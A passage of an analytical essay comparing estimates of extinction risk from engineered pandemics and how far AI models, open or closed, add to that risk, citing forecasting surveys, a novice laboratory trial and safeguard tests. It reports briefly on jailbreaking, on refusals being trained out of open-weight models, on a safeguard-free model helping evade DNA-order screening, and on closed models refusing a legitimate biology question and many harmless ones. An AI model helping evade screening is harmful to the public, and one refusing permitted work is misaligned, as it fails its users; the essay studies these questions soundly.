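- They multiply by four, on the assumption that a quarter of the world's relevant research takes place in the United States.
- They multiply by 1 in 10,000, their guess at the chance that such a pandemic would end in extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation.

The first two adjustments give an annual pandemic risk of 0.016% to 0.8%. The third gives an annual existential risk of 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁷, or about 1 in 60 million to 1 in 1.25 million.

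The intermediate result, an annual chance of a pandemic of 0.016% to 0.8%, adds up to between 1.6% and 55% over a century. The conference participants' 30% for an engineered pandemic that kills at least a million people falls inside that range. The two methods' estimates of how likely a pandemic is could therefore be consistent, but their estimates of how likely it is to kill everyone differ widely. The survey medians imply that about 1 in 15 engineered pandemics that kill a million people would do so, while the second method assumes 1 in 10,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their 1 in 10,000 figure "somewhat arbitrary", and no data on pandemics could settle which figure is closer to the truth.

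### Extrapolating from past attacks

The third method uses a power law, a mathematical pattern in which large events become rarer at a constant rate as their size grows. If α is the exponent that sets this rate, the share of attacks that kill more than N people is:

P(more than N deaths) = N^(−α)

Earlier research had estimated α at about 0.5 for terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, so an attack ten times as deadly is about a third as likely. Putting 5 billion deaths into the formula gives 0.000014, or about 1 attack in 70,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume one attack a year and suppose that 10% of attacks on this scale would lead to extinction, for instance because society broke down afterwards. This gives an annual extinction risk of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶.

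They repeat the calculation for war, using data on 97 wars between 1820 and 1997. The exponent is 0.41, so about 1 war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. They assume a new war every two years, a 10% chance that biological weapons cause the deaths, and again a 10% chance that extinction follows. This gives an extinction probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year.

The results depend heavily on the exponent, α. If α for terrorism were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the risk would be about nine times lower, and if it were 0.4, about nine times higher. Nobody can measure α at the scale that matters, because the formula has to extrapolate from attacks that killed a handful of people to one that kills billions. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues more generally that past data can inform an estimate of existential risk but are mostly unreliable in the range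 that matters.

The curve is also based mainly on weapons that spread between people rarely or not at all, such as anthrax and chemical weapons. A contagious disease keeps spreading after the attack, so the curve may be too low for an attack with one. It could equally be too high, because the pattern may not continue to 5 billion deaths. Quarantines, vaccines or immunity might stop a disease long before then.

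### Why the methods disagree

Spread evenly over the 92 years from 2008 to 2100, the survey's 2% comes to about 0.02% a year. That is over 100 times the combined power-law estimate for terrorism and war. It is about 270 times the high end of the range for laboratory research and nearly 14,000 times the low end.

Much of this gap exists because the methods cover different dangers. The second method covers one kind of research at roughly its present scale, and the third covers attacks like those of the past. The conference participants could consider anything that might happen before 2100, including attacks with technology that did not exist in 2008. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that their historical models leave out technology that makes advanced bioweapons much easier to build, which they regard as the main source of future risk. They kept the low figures to be conservative, and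 still found that reducing extinction risk could be more cost-effective than reducing smaller biological risks.

The low figures are estimates for a narrower question than the survey's, and each depends on at least one guess that could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The survey covers the right question, but the reasoning behind its estimates isn't shown. The low figures therefore should not be treated as a correction of the survey by harder evidence.

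### Pamlin and Armstrong on synthetic biology

*12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015) gives two probabilities for each risk over the next hundred years. The first is for reaching the "infinite threshold", a disaster big enough to start a chain of events that could end civilisation. The second is for an "infinite impact", the end of all human life or a collapse into great suffering from which civilisation never recovers. For synthetic biology, the design and construction of biological systems, the estimates are 1% for the threshold and 0.01% for the impact. For a global pandemic, they are 5% and 0.0001%.

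According to these numbers, 1 in 100 synthetic-biology disasters that cross the threshold would end civilisation for good, compared with 1 in 50,000 pandemics. Pamlin and Armstrong say the figure for pandemics is low because disease leaves infrastructure and the rest of the ecosystem intact, so survivors could recover. But an engineered disease that attacked only people would also leave these intact. Their synthetic-biology category also includes pathogens that attack a crucial part of the ecosystem, which may account for part of the difference, but they don't explain why the proportion should be 500 times higher for synthetic biology.

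They describe their figures as placeholders, assembled from existing estimates until someone produces better ones. Their sources for synthetic biology include the 2008 survey, which gave 2% for extinction. Their own figure is 0.01%, which is 200 times smaller even though it covers a broader outcome. They do not show how they combined the survey with their other sources to reach it.

Many readers will have seen a different figure in Aird (2020), a database of existential-risk estimates. It lists Pamlin and Armstrong's figure for synthetic biology as 0.0001%, the same as their figure for a global pandemic, but the original figure is 0.01%. The database also gives the top of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's annual range for laboratory research as 8 × 10⁻⁵, which is a hundred times too high, and suggests that the range may describe natural pandemics.

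The drift can affect words as well as numbers. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that the astronomer Martin Rees thinks humanity has about a 50% chance of going extinct. Aird's database lists Rees's 2003 estimate as no better than a fifty-fifty chance that our present civilisation will survive the century. A civilisation can fall without everyone dying, so its fall is much more likely than human extinction.

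### Fodor's five steps

James Fodor published a much lower estimate in a 2020 response to Ord. He divided extinction by an engineered pandemic into five steps, each conditional on the ones before it.

| Step, within the next century | Fodor's probability |
|---|---|
| A pathogen capable of causing human extinction is biologically possible | 1% |
| The technology to make it becomes available | 10% |
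| Some person or organisation makes and releases it | 20% |
| The public-health response fails in all major countries | 10% |
| Medicine fails to produce tests, treatments or vaccines in time | 10% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives 0.000002, or 0.0002%. Fodor first judged the steps in words and then converted the words to numbers, so "very unlikely" became 1% and "unlikely" became 10%. He says that nobody should take the result very seriously and that he offers it to show how far he disagrees with Ord.

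His strongest argument concerns the first step. Even a disease that killed 90% of people would leave about 800 million alive. If humanity could recover from a population of about 7,000, a pathogen would have to cause the deaths of more than 99.9999% of people to prevent recovery, either directly or through the disorder that followed. The worst historical cases fall well short of that. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite Native American peoples who lost between 86% and 98% of their population after Europeans arrived, often to several new diseases at once. A worldwide loss of 98% would still leave about 160 million people. Fodor adds that improving one property of a pathogen tends to weaken another.

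On the third step, he argues that very few groups want to kill everyone and that even a ruthless state would gain little from a weapon it could not control. Nuclear weapons deter enemies because a government can test them in public, but a government that proved it had a deadly pathogen would give other countries the information they needed to prepare a defence. Millett and Snyder-Beattie are less confident. They found no evidence that any state had tried to build a weapon capable of causing extinction, but they think deterrence could give states a reason to try if the ban on biological weapons broke down.

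Fodor also argues that Ord counts only one effect of wider access to biotechnology, which is that more people will be able to misuse it. More people will also be able to develop tests and vaccines, and far more researchers work on preventing disease than on causing it. This is a fair point about most diseases, but how much such defensive work lowers the risk of extinction depends on whether defences can arrive before the disease has spread.

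### Replies to Fodor

Aird's database notes that Will Bradshaw criticised some of these inputs. Bradshaw agrees that causing extinction with a pandemic would be extremely hard today, but he finds the 1% for biological possibility oddly low. He argues that natural selection doesn't tend to produce pathogens that kill all their hosts, and often works against them, so their absence in nature is weak evidence about what deliberate design could achieve. He expects people's ability to search for such pathogens to improve drastically over the century.

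He also rejects the idea that nobody would want such a weapon. The Soviet Union spent enormous sums on biological weapons meant to spread widely and kill civilians, whether or not this made strategic sense. This is good evidence that states sometimes pursue weapons that would be irrational to use. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because a weapon meant to devastate an enemy falls far short of one that kills everybody.

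Another reply is that multiplying the steps of one route gives only the probability of that route, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. The result also depends on how words are converted to numbers. Fodor uses "unlikely" for three of the steps, so someone who takes it to mean 20% rather than 10% will get a total eight times as high. If all five steps were equally probable, each would need a probability of about 51% to produce Ord's 1 in 30, compared with about 7% for Fodor's total.

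Specialists often decline to explain publicly why they think an attack is feasible, because the explanation might help an attacker. Bradshaw warned Fodor that some people would disagree with him without saying why, and others would disagree silently. The published debate is therefore a poor sample of what specialists believe, and outsiders cannot tell whether their private worries are well founded.

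### How much of the gap is a matter of definition?

Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is almost 17,000 times Fodor's 0.0002%. Both estimates cover an engineered pandemic over about a hundred years, but Fodor considers only extinction, while Ord also includes a collapse or dystopia from which humanity never recovers. Someone could accept all of Fodor's reasoning about extinction and still give Ord's broader event a probability above 0.0002%.

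That difference cannot explain most of the gap. Even if nine-tenths of Ord's 1 in 30 came from pandemics that leave survivors but ruin their future, the remaining 0.33% for extinction would still be about 1,700 times Fodor's estimate. Ord also appears fairly optimistic that humanity would recover from a collapse, so the share is probably smaller than nine-tenths. Ord and Fodor disagree mainly about whether biotechnology will be able to produce a pathogen that kills nearly everyone, and whether defences would fail against it.

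Ord's figure is close to the conference survey's 2%, even though the survey covered only extinction. This agreement adds little support for either figure, because the estimates came from a small group of people. Aird warns that estimators in this field had often seen each other's numbers and talked at length. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, published the 2008 survey. Ord, Armstrong and Snyder-Beattie all worked there, and Ord and Snyder-Beattie gave input to *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*. Members of this group still published figures that differ by orders of magnitude, which suggests that the choice of method mattered more than whom they knew.

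### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried to improve on individual guesses by having forecasters argue with one another. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in biological risks, AI, nuclear war, climate change or existential risk in general.

The tournament had four stages, and participants could revise their forecasts throughout. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these into mixed teams. In the fourth, teams could read another team's written reasoning.

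The organisers rewarded accuracy on short-term questions. For questions about 2100, they asked participants to predict what the other forecasters would say and rewarded those who came closest. They also rewarded persuasive explanations.

In the tournament, a "catastrophe" meant an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, which would be about 800 million people today. "Extinction" meant that the world's population falls below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts for an engineered pathogen by 2100. The experts' column includes only specialists in biological risk.

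| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biological-risk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction | 0.01% | 1% |

The specialists' estimates are about four times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and a hundred times for extinction. If the medians are a fair guide, the specialists thought about one engineered catastrophe in three would end in extinction, and the superforecasters about one in eighty. The 2008 survey and the laboratory model differ in the same way, because forecasters disagree much less about whether someone will cause a terrible pandemic than about whether it could kill almost everyone.

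Both groups gave lower probabilities than the 2008 conference participants, who put the chance of an engineered pandemic killing a billion people at 10%. The tournament used a lower death threshold, which should have made its figures higher. For extinction, the specialists' estimate of 1% is half the 2008 median of 2%. The superforecasters' 0.01% is 200 times lower than that median but 50 times higher than Fodor's estimate for almost the same event.

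The groups' estimates did not converge despite months of argument, which puzzled the organisers. One likely reason is that nothing happened during the tournament that could show either side to be wrong about 2100. A superforecaster can point out that no pandemic has come close to ending humanity, and a biologist can answer that no earlier century had these tools. Both statements are true, and the participants could not use events in 2022 to decide how much weight to give each.

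The incentives may also have made it easy to disagree. Participants could earn a reward for correctly predicting the other group's forecast without changing their own, so they had much less reason to adopt the opposing view than to understand it.

The groups also differed in their ties to effective altruism, a movement that gives existential risk a high priority. About 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People may go to such meetups because they already worry about extinction, or may start to worry after going. Either way, the experts' higher figures may partly reflect who chooses to work on these risks. That would not make the figures wrong, since people who judge a danger serious have good reason to study it.

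Forecasters in the tournament also estimated the probability of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years. The organisers sorted the arguments into those for forecasts of 6.3% or less and those for 7.69% or more, which suggests that the middle forecast was near 7%. One percent of humanity is about 80 million people today, several times the estimated death toll of COVID-19.

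These questions don't cover dystopia. The tournament defined catastrophe and extinction by how many people die or survive, so a permanent dictatorship over eight billion people would count as neither.

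## How much does AI, open or closed, add to pandemic risk?

Forecasters who expect AI to make human-caused epidemics more likely have estimated that the annual risk would rise by about one percentage point once AI models can coach people through making a virus. The largest experiment so far, using mid-2025 models, found no increase in the number of beginners who could do the laboratory work, but models have improved considerably since then. The main forecasting study does not separate the effect of open weights from that of other policies, so the risk added by AI in general is much better understood than the risk added by open-weights models.

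### The 2025 forecasting study

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. It announced the results in July 2025 in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Participants estimated the probability for 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, then estimated it again under thirteen assumptions about what AI could do by early 2026. The table gives the experts' medians for the main cases.

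| What the experts assume | Annual risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' answers were similar. If the annual risk stayed at 0.3% for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3%. At 1.5% it would be about 14%.

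The 0.3% estimate already accounts for the chance the experts gave of AI reaching these capabilities in time. An expert who puts the risk at 0.3% overall, and at 1.5% if AI matches the virologists, can give AI at most a 20% chance of matching them, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. This arithmetic doesn't have to hold for medians, but it suggests that the baseline was low partly because the experts expected AI to take longer to get this good.

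The error bars on the institute's chart of these answers show the 95% confidence interval for each median, which indicates how far the median might move if the institute had recruited a different set of experts. They do not show the disagreement among the experts, which is much larger, as the institute's next survey showed.

### What the safeguards were

The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is the study's most encouraging result. It removes about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. It matters to the open-weights debate because the experts had to assume, among other things, that weights were closed.

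The 0.4% figure assumes both packages of safeguards. The first requires the strongest models to be proprietary, meaning that their weights stay closed, and requires developers to protect them against jailbreaking, the use of trick prompts to get past a model's refusals. The second legally requires companies in the major economies that make synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders for suspicious requests.

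The key findings in the institute's memo on the study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, mention only measures against jailbreaking and the screening of orders. The requirement that models be proprietary, with closed weights, appears further down, where a reader could easily miss it.

The institute's summary and memo give a figure only for the two packages together. Even a separate figure for the AI package would not isolate the effect of closed weights, because the experts judged them jointly with protection against jailbreaking. Combining the two was reasonable, since protection against jailbreaking does little for an open-weights model, which anyone can retrain. But the study has no scenario in which weights are open and companies screen every order, which is the one a supporter of open release would most want to see. The published result is compatible with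 a risk in that scenario close to 0.4%, if screening accounts for nearly all of the reduction, or close to 1.25%, if it accounts for little.

### A test that AI had already passed

The troubleshooting test in the study is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix problems in virology experiments. SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risks from AI, developed it with the Center for AI Safety. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists in direct comparisons.

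Most participants in the forecasting study did not expect AI to match the top team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute thinks AI could probably also do a second thing on its list by then, which was to give good long-form answers to questions about biological threats. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models and found that the best score on the text-only part of the virology test more than quadrupled between November 2022 and April 2025.

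Taken literally, the experts' conditional answer therefore implied that the annual risk rose to 1.5% in the spring of 2025. But when the institute surveyed a new panel of 77 people about nearly the same event later that year, their median was again 0.3%. The new question also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage, which should have made the figure slightly higher, if anything. The new panel had a larger share of superforecasters, but superforecasters had answered much like the experts the first time.

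One plausible explanation is that the first panel, in early 2025, took an AI's ability to outdo a team of virologists on the test as a sign that it could also turn a beginner into a virologist. These are different abilities, and the new panel was taking part in a project that measured the second one directly.

### The novice trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. For eight weeks, participants worked without a teacher on tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models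 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models included o3, which had already matched the virologists, and they ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost identical, so the trial is not evidence that AI made people worse at the tasks.

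The trial is also weak evidence that AI made no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few people succeeding, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

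Other results point to a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, the one task that most people managed, compared with 55% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The share of people who reached a given stage was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 stages tracked. In a statistical model that pools all the tasks, AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by an estimated 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this model after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

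The participants' experience helps explain why a model that excelled on the test did not help them more. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what careful work looks like. Over the eight weeks, the AI users became less convinced that AI was helping, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. On one task the models often gave wrong answers, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Heavy users did no better than light users on the one task where the researchers could compare them.

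### What forecasters had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares the panel's median forecasts with the outcome.

| | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well |
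|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. All the groups expected AI to help, and the whole panel's median forecast for people with AI was five times too high. The virologists were the least accurate, overestimating the success rate more than fourfold for people without AI and nearly eightfold for people with it. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for someone who has never done it. But there were only 17 virologists, so the difference between the groups could be partly due to chance.

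Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, thirty did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the results most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

This change is small compared with the disagreement within the panel. The middle half of the first answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range was much narrower in the second survey, which Parry and colleagues take as a sign of growing consensus. But the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial results, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

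It makes sense that the risk estimates moved less than the forecasts about novices, because a beginner with a chatbot is only one possible source of an outbreak. Others include accidents in professional laboratories and attacks by states or trained scientists, and a trial with undergraduates has little bearing on these. When the panel imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median risk estimate rose to 0.7%. It rose to 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded, close to the first panel's 1.25% for a scenario in which AI lets half of non-experts make influenza. The two panels thus roughly agreed on the risk if such skill became widespread, but differed on how soon they expected that to happen.

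### From uplift to a probability of attack

Uplift is how much access to an AI system improves what a person can do. Estimating the probability of an epidemic from uplift requires further assumptions, which Righetti (2025) sets out in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. Righetti's model covers only individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus and start an epidemic. It combines the number of people with various levels of education, the share who could make a virus, the share who would be caught or stopped, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack causes an epidemic.

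Without further help from AI, the estimated chance of such an epidemic is 0.15% a year. Righetti then assumes that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and that it also helps attackers plan. If there are no new safeguards, the annual chance rises to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. In the model, the number of people able to carry out an attack grows elevenfold, but the risk grows only sevenfold because most of the people who gain this ability belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try.

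Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave their own estimates, and their medians rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. Righetti's 90% intervals are very wide and overlap, running from 0.02% to 1.4% before the improvement in AI and from 0.15% to 13% after it. There is no record of past cases that could narrow them much. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cybersecurity experts can consult decades of incident reports, whereas the number of sophisticated modern biological attacks is effectively zero.

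Righetti's 1.0% is similar to the forecasting panel's 1.25% and 1.5%, but the estimates are not independent. Righetti used a forecasting survey as one of his sources, and the Forecasting Research Institute helped run a survey for the report. His estimate also covers a narrower event, which excludes accidents and state actors.

The trial's best estimate is that the models of mid-2025 had not yet provided any of the 10-point increase that Righetti assumes. The trial does not quite rule out that increase, because at the top of its confidence interval, success would have risen from 6.6% to about 17%, or nearly 11 points. However, its tasks were easier than making influenza from scratch. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work and never asked anyone to combine the separate tasks into one project.

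### Newer models

In its post on the results, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site calls the trial a snapshot of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues also warn against reading it as an estimate of the worst that the strongest models could do. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat with 2026 models, and 11% in a repeat in 2030. These predictions are cautious, and the field's earlier forecasts about the virology test were more than five years too slow.

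Scores on the virology test have continued to rise. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) puts OpenAI's newest flagship model at about 61%, compared with 21.6% for experts. That is about 17 points above o3's score but only about three above the previous flagship's. The new model also did worse than its predecessor on two other biology tests, so SecureBio sees no sudden jump in ability.

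Whether higher scores mean more help for beginners depends on what held the beginners back in 2025. Newer models should help considerably more if the main obstacle was wrong answers from the models, but not much more if it was that beginners lacked hands-on skill or did not know what to ask. The trial provides evidence of both problems but cannot show which mattered more.

Results are very different for work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual Use In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners spent up to 13 hours on written biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The AI model often did better alone than with a beginner using it. This supports the idea that users' skill is part of what limits uplift, and it implies that uplift could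 grow without any new model as people get better at using existing ones.

These results appear to mark a change from an earlier finding. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, describes an experiment by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which 45 participants drew up plans for a biological attack. Teams with AI did not score significantly higher than teams with only the internet. The two experiments measured different skills, so the contrast can't be attributed to better models alone.

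*LLMs Didn't Help Novices Build Viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the trial important but argues that AI's help to novices is probably the wrong focus for existential risk. Hong and colleagues lend this some support by suggesting that trained scientists can spot a model's mistakes, ask precise questions and fit the answers into work they already know how to do. A small group of professionals might therefore gain more from AI than a large number of amateurs, and they would start much closer to a dangerous result. The trial did not measure how much AI helps professionals.

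### How far behind are open-weight models?

None of these experiments compared open models with closed ones. The novice trial comes closest, though unintentionally, because its closed models ran without safety classifiers. Its participants therefore had roughly what users of an equally capable open-weight model would have.

Open-weight models have since passed that level of general ability. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, a newsletter, reports that the research group Epoch AI estimates they have lagged closed models by about four months since January 2026, the same as Mozilla's figure. The real gap is probably longer, because Epoch's definition of catching up is generous and developers don't release some of their strongest closed models. But even with a 12-month lag, the top of the Singapore researchers' range, the open models of December 2026 would match the closed models of December 2025,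 and the newest model in the trial dates from August 2025.

The four-month figure refers to general ability, and there are fewer direct comparisons in biology. In August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become if misused. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology, and it still did worse than o3. That was reassuring about one model at the time, but o3 could itself match the virologists.

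A comparison from September 2026 suggests that open models have caught up with closed ones for some purposes. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a researcher asked several models one legitimate laboratory question and had a molecular biologist grade the reports. The best answers from two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 85%, and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5 scored 75%. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer. This is an anecdote based on one question and one grader, and the question did not test anything dangerous. But it shows why a biologist with honest intentions might prefer an open model.

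Open and closed models differ far more clearly in what they refuse. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of 52 models with 542 questions, some hazardous and some harmless. The most cautious closed models refused almost all the hazardous questions, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Even that figure overstates how well open models' refusals protect against misuse, since anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

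A closed model's safeguards can also change after release. Its developer can repair them, but can also weaken them without telling anybody. During the three months in which SecureBio was completing its test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro began refusing considerably more of the hazardous questions, and two other developers' models began refusing fewer. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports changes on harmless questions too. One Anthropic model answered only about 37% of them in October and 57% in early November.

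Open weights therefore add more danger when the safeguards on closed models work well, because open models are then the easier source of help. In the 2026 experiment with written problems, about 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. If that were still true everywhere, an attacker would gain little by switching to an open model of the same ability. But every version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its full safeguards refused all the requests in SecureBio's test of evading DNA-order screening, while a version with its biological safeguards removed scored about 70%.

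That last result also bears on the 2025 forecasts. The experts' 0.4% estimate assumed both DNA screening and closed, well-guarded models. If an unguarded model can help people evade screening, the two sets of safeguards are not independent, and screening would probably achieve less with open models of this ability.

Besides chatbots, AI could add to pandemic risk through the specialised tools biologists use to predict or design biological molecules. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary of the biology chapter in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reports that only 3% of 375 such tools have any safeguards. Many of these tools are already open, and a rule that covered only the largest language models would not apply to them.

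## What do panels asked about both dangers say?

Experts asked about both dangers tend to rate them similarly. In a June 2026 study from MIT, the average probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was 21% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks and 18% for power centralisation. In an earlier survey, as many AI researchers were seriously concerned about engineered viruses as about authoritarian control. But none of these questions was specifically about an engineered pandemic or a permanent dictatorship, so the results only weakly suggest that experts would rate those two outcomes similarly.

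### Why ask the same people?

Whether an engineered pandemic or permanent dystopia looks more likely can depend on which authors' estimates are compared. Ord's 1 in 30 for an engineered pandemic is about 11 times the 80,000 Hours estimate of 0.3% for stable totalitarianism, but Caplan's 5% for permanent totalitarianism is 25,000 times Fodor's 0.0002% for extinction by an engineered pandemic. The four estimates cover different events and periods, and they also depend on each author's pessimism and knowledge at the time.

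Asking one panel about both dangers removes some of these problems. If a pessimist triples every probability, the ratio between the two answers stays the same. The panelists also answer both questions on the same date, having seen the same AI models and news, and usually use one time period and one definition of disaster.

Asking a single panel about both dangers does not remove bias towards one of them. Virologists might overrate pandemics, political scientists might overrate coups, and AI experts may know little about either. Large panels that cover both dangers are rare, and the 2022 tournament was not one of them.

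### The MIT study

MIT FutureTech, a research group, ran the study with the University of Queensland. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, who answered in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 categories of AI risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

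They did this twice. In the "business as usual" scenario, governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives these results for the two categories closest to the dangers in the open-weights debate:

| | Weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm | Power centralisation |
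|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | 21.0% | 18.0% |
| 95% interval for that average | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| Catastrophe by 2030, pragmatic mitigations | 12% | 11% |
| Average severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Experts who claimed expertise | 84 | 80 |

The intervals overlap so much that the study gives no good reason to rank one category above the other. The intervals cover only uncertainty about the average, and individual answers varied more widely. The MIT researchers report that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. They list power centralisation among the categories with the most disagreement, which they attribute to the lack of a historical record to anchor the estimates.

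The study also loses much of the advantage of using a single panel. Experts gave probabilities only for categories in which they claimed expertise. Of the 272 experts on the panel, 84 rated one of these two dangers and 80 rated the other, so at most 80 rated both, and possibly none did. The two averages may therefore come largely from different people, each judging the danger they work on.

Everyone did answer one other question, about the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, and power centralisation came second, chosen by 23.5%. This supports the impression that the panel took the two about equally seriously, but the answers don't show how likely anyone thought either was.

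The experts could revise their answers between rounds, but the report gives only the final probabilities, so it doesn't show whether the panel converged. Some experts changed their minds, including one who wrote that other experts' comments had led them to revise their scores for competition between AI developers. Another kept an earlier judgement about environmental harm. The researchers pre-filled each person's previous answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged.

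### What the two categories contain

The weapons category covers malware, explosives, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers published five comments on it, chosen partly because they were representative. Four are about cyberattacks. The fifth mentions biology once, in a list of tools whose developers, in the commenter's view, should be responsible for their safety. The sample is small, but it suggests that many of the experts behind the 21% were thinking more about cyberattacks than biological weapons.

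Biology is more prominent in another category, "dangerous capabilities", which scored 21.5%. One expert wrote that specialised biology models pose massive risks if they advance. Another expected more harm partly because open models were spreading faster than safety tests and regulation could keep up. The two categories overlap, and the researchers say an AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon could plausibly belong in both. Adding the two percentages would therefore count some of the same disasters twice.

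The comments on power centralisation are mostly economic. Besides the expert who cited the stock market, one worried about poorer countries falling behind, another about AI companies buying up property and raising the cost of living, and another about large companies forcing AI start-ups to close. Only one of the five described something close to authoritarian control, in which companies sell personal data to a government that uses it for surveillance. Surveillance, censorship and propaganda also have their own category, so the 18% excludes part of the political danger and includes much that is unrelated to dictatorship.

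### What counted as a catastrophe

The broad definition of "catastrophic" makes these figures even less specific to the two dangers. MIT FutureTech listed ten kinds of harm, each with its own threshold, and told the experts to use the highest level that any of the ten reached. More than a million deaths counted as catastrophic, as did $100 billion in financial losses, a total surveillance state, and "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in".

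Some of these outcomes are much worse than others. The researchers acknowledge that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. A loss of $100 billion, by contrast, is less than a thousandth of annual world economic output.

An authoritarian takeover that falls short of global collapse or lock-in counts as "severe", one level below "catastrophic". So does an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, the event in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study. But either could easily cost more than $100 billion, which would make it catastrophic under the highest-level rule. Two experts who expected the same events could therefore give different answers if only one of them considered the cost.

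### Why did 18 of the 24 risks reach 10%?

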